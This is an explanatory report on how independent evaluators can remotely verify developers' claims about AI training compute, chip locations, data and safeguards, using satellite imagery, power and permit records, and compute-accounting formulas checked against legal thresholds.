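# Remote verification of AI training compute and infrastructure by third-party evaluators

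## What evaluators are asked to verify, and what "remote" means

Remote verification of AI training means checking a developer's claims about how it trained a model without visiting the data centre where the training ran. These claims include how much computation the training used, where the machines were and what data the model was trained on. The evaluator is independent of the developer and may work for a government, an auditor or a research organisation.

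A training run produces a model from data. The model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the model a batch of data, compares its output with the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with new batches, often for months. Nearly all of the work is multiplying and adding decimal numbers. Each multiplication or addition is one FLOP, and the total number of FLOPs in training is the model's training compute.

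No single chip could finish the job in a useful time, so developers use a cluster, which is a large number of AI chips on a network fast enough for them to work on one job. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second at its peak, and the job keeps it at 40 percent of that peak (a share called utilisation), then 25,000 chips together perform 10^19 operations per second. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations takes 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, defines a large-scale cluster as one with the computing power of thousands of high-end chips under one entity's control, even if the chips are in many places. The developer often does not run these machines itself and may rent them from an operator, such as a cloud company.

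Baker and colleagues give several reasons why testing a finished model without examining its history falls short. Outsiders cannot test a model that a company uses only internally, and a dishonest developer may recognise the tester and provide a tamer version. Testing also does not show whether a model is easy to misuse because its safeguards were always weak or because someone removed them by fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training.

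Chips are the easiest training input to track, because electricity has many other uses and data and algorithms take up almost no physical space. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that the chip supply is concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making roughly 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

### The legal thresholds

Legislators use training compute to determine which developers owe special duties. These were the thresholds that mattered most to evaluators in early December 2026.

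| Jurisdiction | Threshold | Consequence of crossing it | Status | Must the developer report the figure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | More than 10^25 floating-point operations | Presumption that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk | Applicable since August 2025 | Yes, to the European Commission |
| California | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Duties to publish a transparency report and to report serious incidents | In effect since January 2026 | Not among the listed items |
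| New York | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Much the same duties as in California | Law enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Not among the listed items |

The European threshold comes from Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which also lets the Commission change it. California's comes from SB 53, whose text the legal archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition as California, and the governor signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both states impose further duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

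These state laws have so far survived federal pressure. The main federal attempts to override state AI laws have been an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The pending federal FRONTIER Act would cover only developers training models with more than 10^26 operations (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Its House co-author is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would stand (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

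Two details of the state definitions make an evaluator's work harder. First, the compute count includes the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer, so the legal total may cover several jobs run months apart on different machines. Second, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model for which it *intends* to use that much compute, and at that point an evaluator has little to examine beyond the plan.

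The compute figure comes from the developer. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and must record the compute in its technical documentation. California and New York do not require developers to include training compute in their transparency reports. These reports must state the model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, and the largest developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. New York's regulator can consider additional reporting requirements, which could come to include training compute.

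California's legislators evidently saw the difficulty, since they told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and aim for ones "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers several things verifiable by outsiders "today or in the near future": the amount, allocation and location of compute, the provenance of training data, and compliance with safety protocols. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue that enforcement rests on self-reporting because no technical means of verifying training exists. The two positions are closer than they seem, because the board includes audits by people, which require access and some trust, while Peigné and colleagues mean a proof that would convince someone who trusts nobody. Peigné and colleagues are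 promoting their own scheme, but the American statutes support their claim that enforcement currently rests on self-reporting.

### Five claims

A developer's account of a training run usually bundles together several claims, and evidence for one may be worthless for another.

The thresholds depend on the claim about the amount of compute, which consists of a number of operations and a rule for which jobs count towards it.

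The location of the chips matters mostly for export controls and for deciding whose law applies. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers renting restricted chips through overseas data centres, and Nvidia, the chip designer, announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Verifying a chip's location does not show what the chip is running.

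Some claims concern the training data, for example that the developer held a licence for it or that it contained no prohibited biological sequences. Baker and colleagues think methods that monitor large-scale computation could verify a rule about 90 percent of a frontier model's training data. These methods may be unable to verify a rule about all of it, because training on a small amount of forbidden data takes only a small amount of compute.

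Safeguards are the most mixed group. Some are properties of code and data that an evaluator could test, such as a filter on the training set. Others concern people's conduct and access over months, including whether they ran the promised tests at the promised points, whether they stopped when a result was bad, and who could copy the weights.

Completeness is the claim that the developer left nothing relevant out of the other four, and it is the hardest to establish. Suppose a developer declares a training run of 8 × 10^25 operations on its own cluster and says this puts its model below California's threshold. The evaluator checks the logs, the chips and the data, and confirms everything declared about the run. But the developer has also put the model through 4 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning on rented machines in another country. The real total is 1.2 × 10^26, which is over the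 threshold, and no further checking of the declared run would reveal the extra training. To rule it out, the evaluator would have to account for every large cluster the developer could have used.

One undeclared job is enough to refute a developer's claim that it has declared every job, but confirming declared jobs, however many, cannot prove the claim. Harack, Trager and colleagues list this asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims among the field's basic challenges in *Verification for International AI Governance*. An evaluator can therefore verify a compute claim of "at least 8 × 10^25" from the declared run alone, but verifying "at most 8 × 10^25" also requires ruling out undeclared compute. A developer makes an "at most" claim when it says that a law does not apply to it.

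### Declared and undeclared use

Baker and colleagues build their whole framework on this difference. They divide the evaluator's task into checking the uses of compute that a developer or operator has declared, and checking that there are no large undeclared ones. If all declared uses comply with the rules and no undeclared uses exist, then every large-scale use complies. Each half splits again, which gives four subgoals:

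- the declared jobs really happened as described;
- those jobs, as described, have the properties that the rules require;
- the declared clusters did no other large jobs;
- there are no other large clusters.

The four claims about compute, location, data and safeguards mostly belong to the first pair, and completeness is the second pair. Location helps with both, because an evaluator who knows where all the chips are can mostly rule out a hidden cluster.

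The framework also offers a way to judge any proposed scheme. A rule-breaker needs to get past only one of the four subgoals and will choose the one where detection is least likely. If an evaluator would catch a false description 95 percent of the time, a forbidden property 90 percent, a hidden job on a known cluster 80 percent and a hidden cluster 20 percent, then the scheme's overall detection rate is about 20 percent against an opponent who knows these odds. Spending money to raise the 95 percent to 99 would not improve that rate.

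However, Baker and colleagues note that a violator could spread the offence across the categories so that no part looks large. They suggest adding a buffer. If the overall limit is 10^26 operations, the evaluator treats anything above 5 × 10^25 as large in each half of the task, since two amounts below that threshold cannot add up to 10^26. The declared run of 8 × 10^25 in the example above would already have come under scrutiny.

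Not every inquiry needs all four subgoals. An evaluator who only has to confirm that a particular run took place on particular data does not need to search for hidden clusters.

### Three arrangements that go by the name "remote"

People use "remote" for arrangements that give evaluators very different powers, so a report that someone "remotely verified" a training run means little unless the reader knows which arrangement the evaluator had.

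When the operator does not cooperate, the evaluator works from sources such as satellite images and public records, and a state can also use intelligence. Harack and colleagues call these methods unilateral. They think the methods are useful for learning the broad shape of another state's activity, such as its investment in computing or power infrastructure, but do not reliably show in detail what the computers are doing. For example, a photograph of a cooling plant shows that a building gives off heat, but not whether the heat comes from training a model or from answering customers' questions.

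More often, the operator lets the evaluator examine records and systems remotely, either by handing over logs, invoices and job schedules or by providing a login to the software that manages the cluster. This can help verify all five claims to some degree, but everything the evaluator sees has passed through systems the operator controls.

An evaluator who works at the developer's offices is also remote, because only a visit to the data centre itself counts as an on-site inspection. The embedded evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to admit could read code and question engineers face to face, which would be very useful for checking claims about data and safeguards. But the cluster may be a thousand kilometres away and belong to another company. From the office, an evaluator learns about it from the same dashboards as the staff, and cannot count the racks or notice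 a hall that no dashboard covers.

The remaining arrangement puts devices on the site and lets the evaluator read them remotely. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes tamper-detecting power meters and monitors of the traffic between chips, which can attest remotely to their measurements and their own integrity. Such add-on devices cannot verify what happens inside the computation. Some visits are also still needed, because somebody has to install the equipment. In discussing security features built into chips, Baker and colleagues point out that random inspections remain necessary unless the hardware is tamper-proof.

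### How much dishonesty to allow for

The evidence an evaluator needs depends on what they suspect, since the missing 4 × 10^25 operations could have quite different explanations.

The omission may be an honest error. For example, the rental may have been charged to another team's budget, so the engineer who added up the total never heard of it. If so, nobody has altered the developer's records, and a second person checking them has a fair chance of finding the job.

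Selective disclosure is a step worse. The developer knows about the rented machines but chooses to read the evaluator's question as being only about the main cluster, and answers truthfully about that cluster without forging anything. To guard against this, the evaluator needs the right to choose which records to see and an independent figure to compare with the reported total, such as the number of chips the developer owns or pays for.

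A developer or operator engaged in determined concealment is willing to falsify evidence, for example by relabeling the training job as customer traffic, editing logs, tampering with a meter or renting machines through a shell company. Records that come only from that party are then of very little use, so the evaluator needs evidence the party could not have fabricated.

Most of the technical literature addresses the last case because it is concerned with treaties between rival states. Baker and colleagues look for methods that would work against states determined to hide a violation. They conclude that, without substantial further research, such states could probably circumvent monitoring built into chips or attached to them. That standard is severe for a company that publishes a compute figure and invites someone to check it. A method that a hostile government could defeat may still catch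 a bookkeeping mistake, so evaluators should state which kinds of misreporting their method could have detected.

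## Observation from outside: satellite images, power supply and public records

An outside observer can often find a large cluster and estimate how many chips it holds without the operator's help. Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, and at a large site the equipment that removes this heat usually stands outdoors, where a satellite can photograph it. From the amount of cooling, the observer can estimate how many megawatts (MW) the computing equipment draws, and then how many chips that power could supply.

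Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) made an early case for this kind of evidence in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a survey of possible methods based on the literature and informal interviews. They listed remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence among the methods a state could use without another state's consent. They expected commercial satellites to pick out cooling units and even the movement of computing equipment, and found infrared imaging particularly promising for concealed sites because the heat of the chips is hard to mask. They also thought an observer could estimate the operations performed at a data centre reasonably well by measuring the energy reaching it, though perhaps only well enough to catch large violations. Researchers have since tried outside observation on about a hundred sites, and some of these expectations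 have proved more accurate than others.

### What each signal measures

From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that maintains a public database of AI data centres, identifies them by a combination of three features: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites are good enough to show when land was cleared and buildings were constructed. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires much sharper images, with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. Epoch usually has some information about where a data centre is before it searches the images. For example, it recognised Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, after reading that the company had data centres there.

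A series of satellite images is good evidence about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken eighteen days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The Federation concedes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". However, the opening was also delayed. Khazna originally planned to open the data centre by the third quarter of 2025, but the date for the first phase slipped to December 2026.

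Images are weaker evidence of whether a finished building is working. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry on a site in Inner Mongolia, relies on coloured smears that turning fans leave in the image, water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the third and fourth buildings at the Texas site looked complete in March 2026, but in late April Oracle, which owns the chips there, still reported only 200 MW in operation, about the capacity of the first two buildings.

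Thermal images have played a small part so far, though they should help here because a running building is warmer than an idle one. Epoch sometimes uses thermal images from drones to judge when a site has started up, but a drone has to fly close to the site. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal images from satellites as a subject for future research. It notes that HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, which should show useful features of buildings. A large cooling-tower fan is 5.5 metres across and would span less than two of its pixels. Wasil and colleagues hoped that concealed sites could be discovered by their heat, which is harder than checking a known site.

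The power supply sets an upper limit on what a site can use. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, a data centre built by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), the local utility published an image labelling one planned substation as 150 MW. A third substation of about the same size later appeared, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred another 150 MW, which broadly agreed with the utility's announcements. Aerial photographs also showed 35 gas turbines in April 2025, when xAI had been offered permits for 15. Cleanview, which tracks power projects for data centres, later counted 12 turbines totalling about 198 MW and added 300 MW from the grid, for a total of roughly 500 MW. Epoch's estimate for the computing equipment is 340 MW. Cooling accounts for part of the difference, and some of the supply may be spare.

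None of this evidence measures the energy a site consumes, which the conversion proposed by Wasil and colleagues requires. They assumed that a state would obtain grid data by espionage or place its own measuring devices on the grid. Cooling units and substations indicate a site's capacity, but Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

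Permits can provide details that satellite images lack, even before construction begins. In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel backup generators. The application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each, and it may include blueprints and the owner's name. Operators often size the generators to carry the whole site, but at the largest AI data centres the backup capacity is increasingly much smaller than the peak load, so an evaluator who relied on total generator capacity would underestimate the site's peak load. Companies also change their plans after filing, and many local governments, especially outside the United States, don't publish permits online.

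Suppliers' disclosures can also help. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* uses those of Solaris, a listed company that rents out gas turbines, to work out that about 400 MW of Solaris' fleet was serving xAI.

### Epoch AI's estimates and their error

Epoch's central quantity is IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment can draw at its peak. Where the number of chips is unknown, Epoch estimates IT power from the cooling equipment:

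IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Epoch estimates each cooling unit's capacity with a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Its inputs are the type of cooling, the number and diameter of the fans, and the unit's floor space. The overhead accounts for the heat that the same equipment removes from power supplies and lighting. To get the power of the whole facility, Epoch multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for others, unless it has better information about the site.

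A cooling unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts from its specifications, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch has found smaller errors in practice. Where it had another figure to compare with, such as an estimate based on a known number of chips, the model's predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. Epoch expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 100 MW, there is therefore about an 80 percent chance that the true value is between roughly 71 and 140 MW.

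Epoch obtained the true cooling capacity of two sites, and its estimates were almost exact. One site was a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, where the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each. The model gave an estimate of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

These checks are encouraging but limited. Epoch's model initially made larger errors and was then tuned on the same reference data, so the agreement partly results from the tuning. The model also depends on someone identifying the equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The test sites were also commercial projects that nobody was trying to hide. The error could be much larger if an owner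 built underground or pumped the heat into a large body of water, two of the evasions that Wasil and colleagues list.

Outside observation is already good enough to catch an exaggerated claim. In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2, a second Memphis site, was the first gigawatt-scale computing cluster, as Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world* reported. Satellite images suggested only 350 MW of cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives 239 MW of IT power for that month. A later stock-market filing by SpaceX described a first cluster of about 110,000 chips with 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch takes this to mean the servers alone, and the number fits its own figure once networking and other equipment are added. The filing is better evidence for the cluster's size than for the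 date, because Epoch matched the filing's stages to the images.

By the end of November 2026, Epoch's database covered 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 GW. Colossus 2 was the largest, at 1,246 MW. Some of the "current" figures include forecasts. For example, Abilene's 824 MW includes two buildings that Epoch assumed were running from November 1, based on how long an earlier building took. Epoch's latest high-resolution image of the site was from July.

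### From megawatts to chips

Suppose an evaluator estimates that a site has 100 MW of IT power and that each chip accounts for about 1.5 kilowatts (kW), including its share of the power used by the server's memory and ordinary processors and by the network. The estimate is then about 67,000 chips (100,000 kW ÷ 1.5 kW).

If the true power per chip is 30 percent higher, at 1.95 kW, the site holds about 51,000 chips. If it is 30 percent lower, at 1.05 kW, the site holds about 95,000. Error in the estimate of total power widens this range. The count is about 37,000 chips with 71 MW and 1.95 kW per chip, and about 133,000 with 140 MW and 1.05 kW, so moderate errors that push the count in the same direction can produce a more than threefold range.

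Three figures from real sites show where 1.5 kW fits:

| Site | IT power | Chips | Power per chip | Chips in 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 340 MW | about 230,000, mostly Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1.48 kW | 68,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, one building | 103 MW | 50,000 Nvidia GB200 | 2.06 kW | 49,000 |
| Colossus 2, first cluster | 239 MW | about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 | 2.17 kW | 46,000 |

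Colossus 1 agrees almost perfectly, but this is weaker evidence because Epoch AI seems to have calculated the site's power from its number of chips. In Epoch's *Colossus 1*, the power rises in exact proportion to the reported number of chips, from 139 MW for the first 100,000 to 278 MW for 200,000. Anthropic's description of the site provides a more independent check. When Anthropic announced in May 2026 that it would use the whole site, it described it as more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips. Those round numbers give about 1.4 kW per chip, so 1.5 kW is a fair figure for chips of that generation.

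For the GB200, a newer and more powerful design, the estimate of 67,000 chips is too high by more than a third. At Abilene's 2.06 kW per chip, 100 MW supplies about 49,000. An evaluator who guesses the wrong generation of chip should therefore expect an error of 30 percent. Epoch guesses the generation from its estimates of which chips each company owned at the time, allowing three months between sale and installation.

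Chip counts can also be misread because the units vary. Epoch usually gives a site's size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match its peak speed. By that measure, the 50,000 chips in one Abilene building count as 127,000. Nvidia's product names can add to the confusion, because one GB200 "superchip" contains two of the processors that the industry usually counts as chips. Converting even a correct count to training compute requires the operator's records of how long the chips ran and how close they came to their peak speed.

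### What the buildings do not reveal

Images taken from outside a data centre do not show whether it is training models or serving customers, or what data it is using. An article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on security policy, points out that the same cluster may also be used for intelligence analysis and military programmes.

An outside observer also cannot see who is using a data center. Epoch AI learned from Anthropic's announcement that Anthropic was the new user of Colossus 1, and assumes that this use began at the start of June 2026. A satellite image from mid-June showed no major change since February, apart from some solar panels next to the building. Without such an announcement, Epoch has to guess. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)".

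Images may not show whether a site is one cluster. Epoch counts buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre if they share an operator or hardware owner, whether or not a network connects them.

Outside observation is therefore of narrow use in checking a developer's claims about a training run. It can show that a declared site exists and whether the site is large enough for the run the developer describes. Baker and colleagues accordingly treat satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements to their main layers of verification.

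### Small, shared and dispersed sites

The method works best on very large buildings. The Federation of American Scientists limits its study mainly to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary commercial buildings with none of the usual features. A site with 5,000 chips at 1.5 kW each would need only 7.5 MW, well below that range. The cooling model also doesn't work for some large buildings, such as Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

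At shared sites, an observer may attribute a building to the wrong company. Epoch's notes, quoted in beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, describe Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio as a mix of weatherproof tents, Meta's own halls and colocation facilities, where companies rent space for their machines. Amazon and Microsoft have data centres nearby. The cooling equipment on a colocation building serves every tenant, so an observer would need contracts or billing records, which are not public, to work out each tenant's share.

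Dispersed sites are even harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that advances in distributed training will let many data centres, each with perhaps 5,000 chips, carry out a large run together. Developers have little reason to work this way while large runs are legal, but a state that had promised not to conduct them might. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips through their narrow supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres.

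Chip sales give an independent total. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* puts sales up to the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch compares reported AI computing capacity with its map of sites and estimates that the map covered 46 percent of the world's capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The gap exists mostly because Epoch leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and has few small or foreign ones. But the unmapped capacity could easily include an undeclared cluster, since one percent of 20 million is 200,000, as many chips as Colossus 1 had in February 2025.

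Sales figures are far too imprecise to reveal a gap of one percent. They rest on companies' financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Customs records could reduce the uncertainty because they track individual shipments across borders, and a sudden surge of imports beyond what a region's declared sites need would justify a closer look. Wasil and colleagues expect violators to respond by using older chips, making their own, or hiding purchases behind shell companies. Customs records also miss chips made and installed in the same country.

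## Records and compute accounting

An evaluator who can see a developer's records can calculate training compute either from the chips and how long they ran or from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Compute accounting centers on comparing the two results to test whether the developer's declared jobs explain all the work its chips did.

Suppose a developer owns 67,000 chips, about as many as a 100 MW site might hold, and declares that it used them for a single 90-day training run.

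### Two formulas

The calculation from the hardware is:

C = N × H × U × L

- C is the training compute, in FLOP.
- N is the number of chips.
- H is the peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second.
- U is utilisation, the average share of that peak speed that the job uses.
- L is how long the job ran, in seconds.

If 67,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, run at 40 percent utilisation for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), they perform 67,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000, or about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

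Three of the four inputs come from ordinary business records. Purchase invoices and inventories give the number and type of chips, and the manufacturer's data sheet gives their peak speed. The cluster's scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs, logs each job's start time, stop time and number of chips. Invoices for rented machines usually state chip-hours (one chip for one hour), which combine N and L. The example comes to about 145 million chip-hours.

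Utilisation is harder to establish, partly because engineers use the word for two measures. Hardware utilisation, the 40 percent in the example, counts every operation the chips execute. Model utilisation counts only the operations the model's design requires and leaves out any the chips repeat. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's research service, puts model utilisation at 20 to 60 percent for training language models. Baker and colleagues give a range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent across all kinds of AI work. An evaluator who knew only the chips and the dates, and assumed 20 to 60 percent utilisation, could place the example anywhere between 1.0 × 10^26 and 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

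A chip's peak speed is typically twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones, so the evaluator needs to know which format the job used. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, some programs that measure compute count a combined multiplication and addition as one operation, while chip specifications usually count it as two. Mixing these conventions produces a factor-of-two error.

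The calculation from the model is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

- P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, most of which are its weights.
- D is the number of training tokens, the short pieces of text that the model processes, counted again each time the developer reuses them.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token, added across the two stages of training. The forward pass, which produces the model's output, takes about two (a multiplication and an addition). The backward pass, which computes how to change each parameter, takes about four. In the example, the developer declares a model with 10^12 parameters and 2 × 10^13 training tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

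This formula is for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models have a "mixture of experts" design that activates only some parameters for each token, so P should be the number of active parameters. If only a tenth of the parameters in the example were active, the declared run would account for 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10^26. The formula also omits some operations that grow with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's result of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation, a difference of about 6 percent.

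The two formulas agree less closely with each other. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which they differed by up to a factor of two when researchers had to guess some of the inputs. They suggest that a regulator treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. The two figures in the example, 2.1 × 10^26 and 1.2 × 10^26, differ by a factor of about 1.7, so the example would pass that test.

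### What the European Commission counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give both formulas and allow developers to use either, or any other method. The estimate must be accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30 percent of the reported figure. The Commission also expects developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

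The legal total should generally include all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The guidelines settle several cases that developers might otherwise treat differently:

| Counts towards the total | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Any computation that directly updates the model's parameters | Recalculating intermediate results to save memory |
| Generating synthetic data (data produced by a model) that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is public |
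| Training other models whose weights the developer builds into the new one | Training a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score answers |
| | Exploratory research, and synthetic-data experiments that fail |
| | Tests of the finished model |

The 30 percent margin allows for the difficulty of estimating compute before training finishes, but it is wide for verification. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold of 10^25, could meet the accuracy standard even if it actually used 1.17 × 10^25. For the declared run of 1.2 × 10^26, the margin is 3.6 × 10^25, more than three times the threshold.

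Six of the Commission's eight worked examples use the 6 × P × D formula, and the other two use the hardware formula with an assumed utilisation of 50 percent. In one of those two, the Commission multiplies a language model's 370,000 Nvidia H100 chip-hours by the chips' peak speed and the assumed 50 percent, and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 30 percent utilisation, the same chip-hours would give about 4.0 × 10^23. Both figures are far below the 10^25 threshold, but for a model near the threshold, the assumed utilisation could determine which side it falls on.

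The exclusions are also hard to verify. Erben and colleagues had advised against excluding particular techniques from the definition, because hardware records cannot separate them. When two processes share a chip, utilisation software cannot report how much of the work each did. To measure the excluded work, developers would have to run it on separate chips, which would be somewhat slower. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) goes further and recommends counting all of a project's compute. This rule would be easier to check, but it would also count research that never changed the model. The Commission excludes research that helps only through "lessons learnt by humans".

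### Reconciling the two figures

An evaluator who wants to know what else the chips did has to account for more than the legal total, because a failed experiment uses chips even though it may not count towards the threshold. Scher and Thiergart describe three steps: the data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, the evaluator checks that the register is correct, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to allow a violation.

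The account for the example looks like this:

| Item | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Operations the chips executed | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| Declared run, counting each necessary operation once | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Repeated operations | 0.6 × 10^26 |
| Declared run including repeats | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| Unexplained | 0.3 × 10^26 |

The unexplained 3 × 10^25 FLOP is three times the EU threshold. Even if a third of it were repeated operations, the remaining 2 × 10^25 would be enough to train a second model that the law presumes to pose systemic risk.

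The evaluator should check the figure for repeated operations before accepting it. Most repetition in training is done to save memory. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations, and storing them all can take more memory than the chips have available, so the training program discards some and recalculates them later. Recalculating every activation amounts to one extra forward pass, or 2 × P × D operations. In the example, this adds 0.4 × 10^26, bringing the declared run to 1.6 × 10^26.

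The other 0.2 × 10^26 needs a different explanation. The developer might say that chips failed and the run restarted from earlier saved copies, but to explain the gap, it would have had to repeat an eighth of the run. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours during the training of Llama 3 reduced model utilisation by only about 1 percent. If the run in the example had lost a similar share, the unexplained amount would be closer to 5 × 10^25. The evaluator should therefore ask for the log of failures and restarts.

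The evaluator also has to be cautious about the 2.1 × 10^26, because the unexplained amount is a small difference between two large numbers. At full speed the cluster could have executed 5.2 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, so one percentage point of utilisation equals about 5 × 10^24 operations. If utilisation was only 35 percent, the chips executed about 1.8 × 10^26 operations and almost nothing is left to explain. To rule out an undeclared job of 10^25 FLOP, the evaluator must know average utilisation to within about two percentage points. The other inputs need similar precision, since the whole cluster could do such a job in a little over four days, and 3,200 of its chips could do it in 90 days.

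Baker and colleagues propose handling this uncertainty with assumptions that a cheating developer cannot exploit. In one version, the evaluator assumes the declared work ran efficiently and calculates how many chip-hours it should have needed. At a model utilisation of 50 percent, which they say developers commonly achieve in training, the declared run would need about 67 million chip-hours. The developer used 145 million, so about 78 million would remain unexplained.

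Alternatively, the evaluator can start from an estimate of all the operations executed and limit how many repeats the developer may claim. If the evaluator allows no repeats, 0.9 × 10^26 operations remain unexplained. If the evaluator accepts one full recalculation of the activations, 0.5 × 10^26 remain unexplained.

Either assumption makes it harder to hide a job, but an honest developer with inefficient code would fail the test. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best utilisation achievable in practice and helping the developer reach it. Developers could also agree to keep repeated operations below a fixed ratio, although banning repetition would make training substantially less efficient. A large amount of unexplained compute is a good reason to ask for more records, but on its own is weak evidence of a hidden training run.

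### Work that is hard to account for

The developer in the example could offer several innocent explanations for the missing 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and some are difficult to check.

A failed run uses chips but leaves no finished model to compare with the logs. An evaluator can test a developer's claim that compute went to a failed run only if the developer kept the code, the data and some checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Developers have less reason to keep these after abandoning a run.

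Small experiments can also complicate compute accounting. One job of 3 × 10^25 FLOP is conspicuous in a scheduler log, but 300 jobs of 10^23 FLOP may look like normal research. They may also be parts of one larger run, with each job starting from the checkpoint that the last one saved. The evaluator would have to trace the checkpoints from job to job, because the developer's staff choose the job names and those names may not show which jobs are connected.

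Reinforcement learning does not fit the second formula well. The model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to favour the better ones. Writing an answer requires only forward passes, which take about two operations per parameter per token. The full six operations apply only to tokens the model trains on. If the model writes ten answers for each one it trains on, a developer that reports only the training tokens leaves out most of the compute.

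The missing compute may also matter more than its size suggests. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which had extra training in reasoning. With a small amount of additional compute, the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose from 48 to 77 percent. Some of the gain came from o1 reasoning for longer before answering. Still, an evaluator who dismissed a few percent of missing compute as rounding error could overlook the training that most improved the model.

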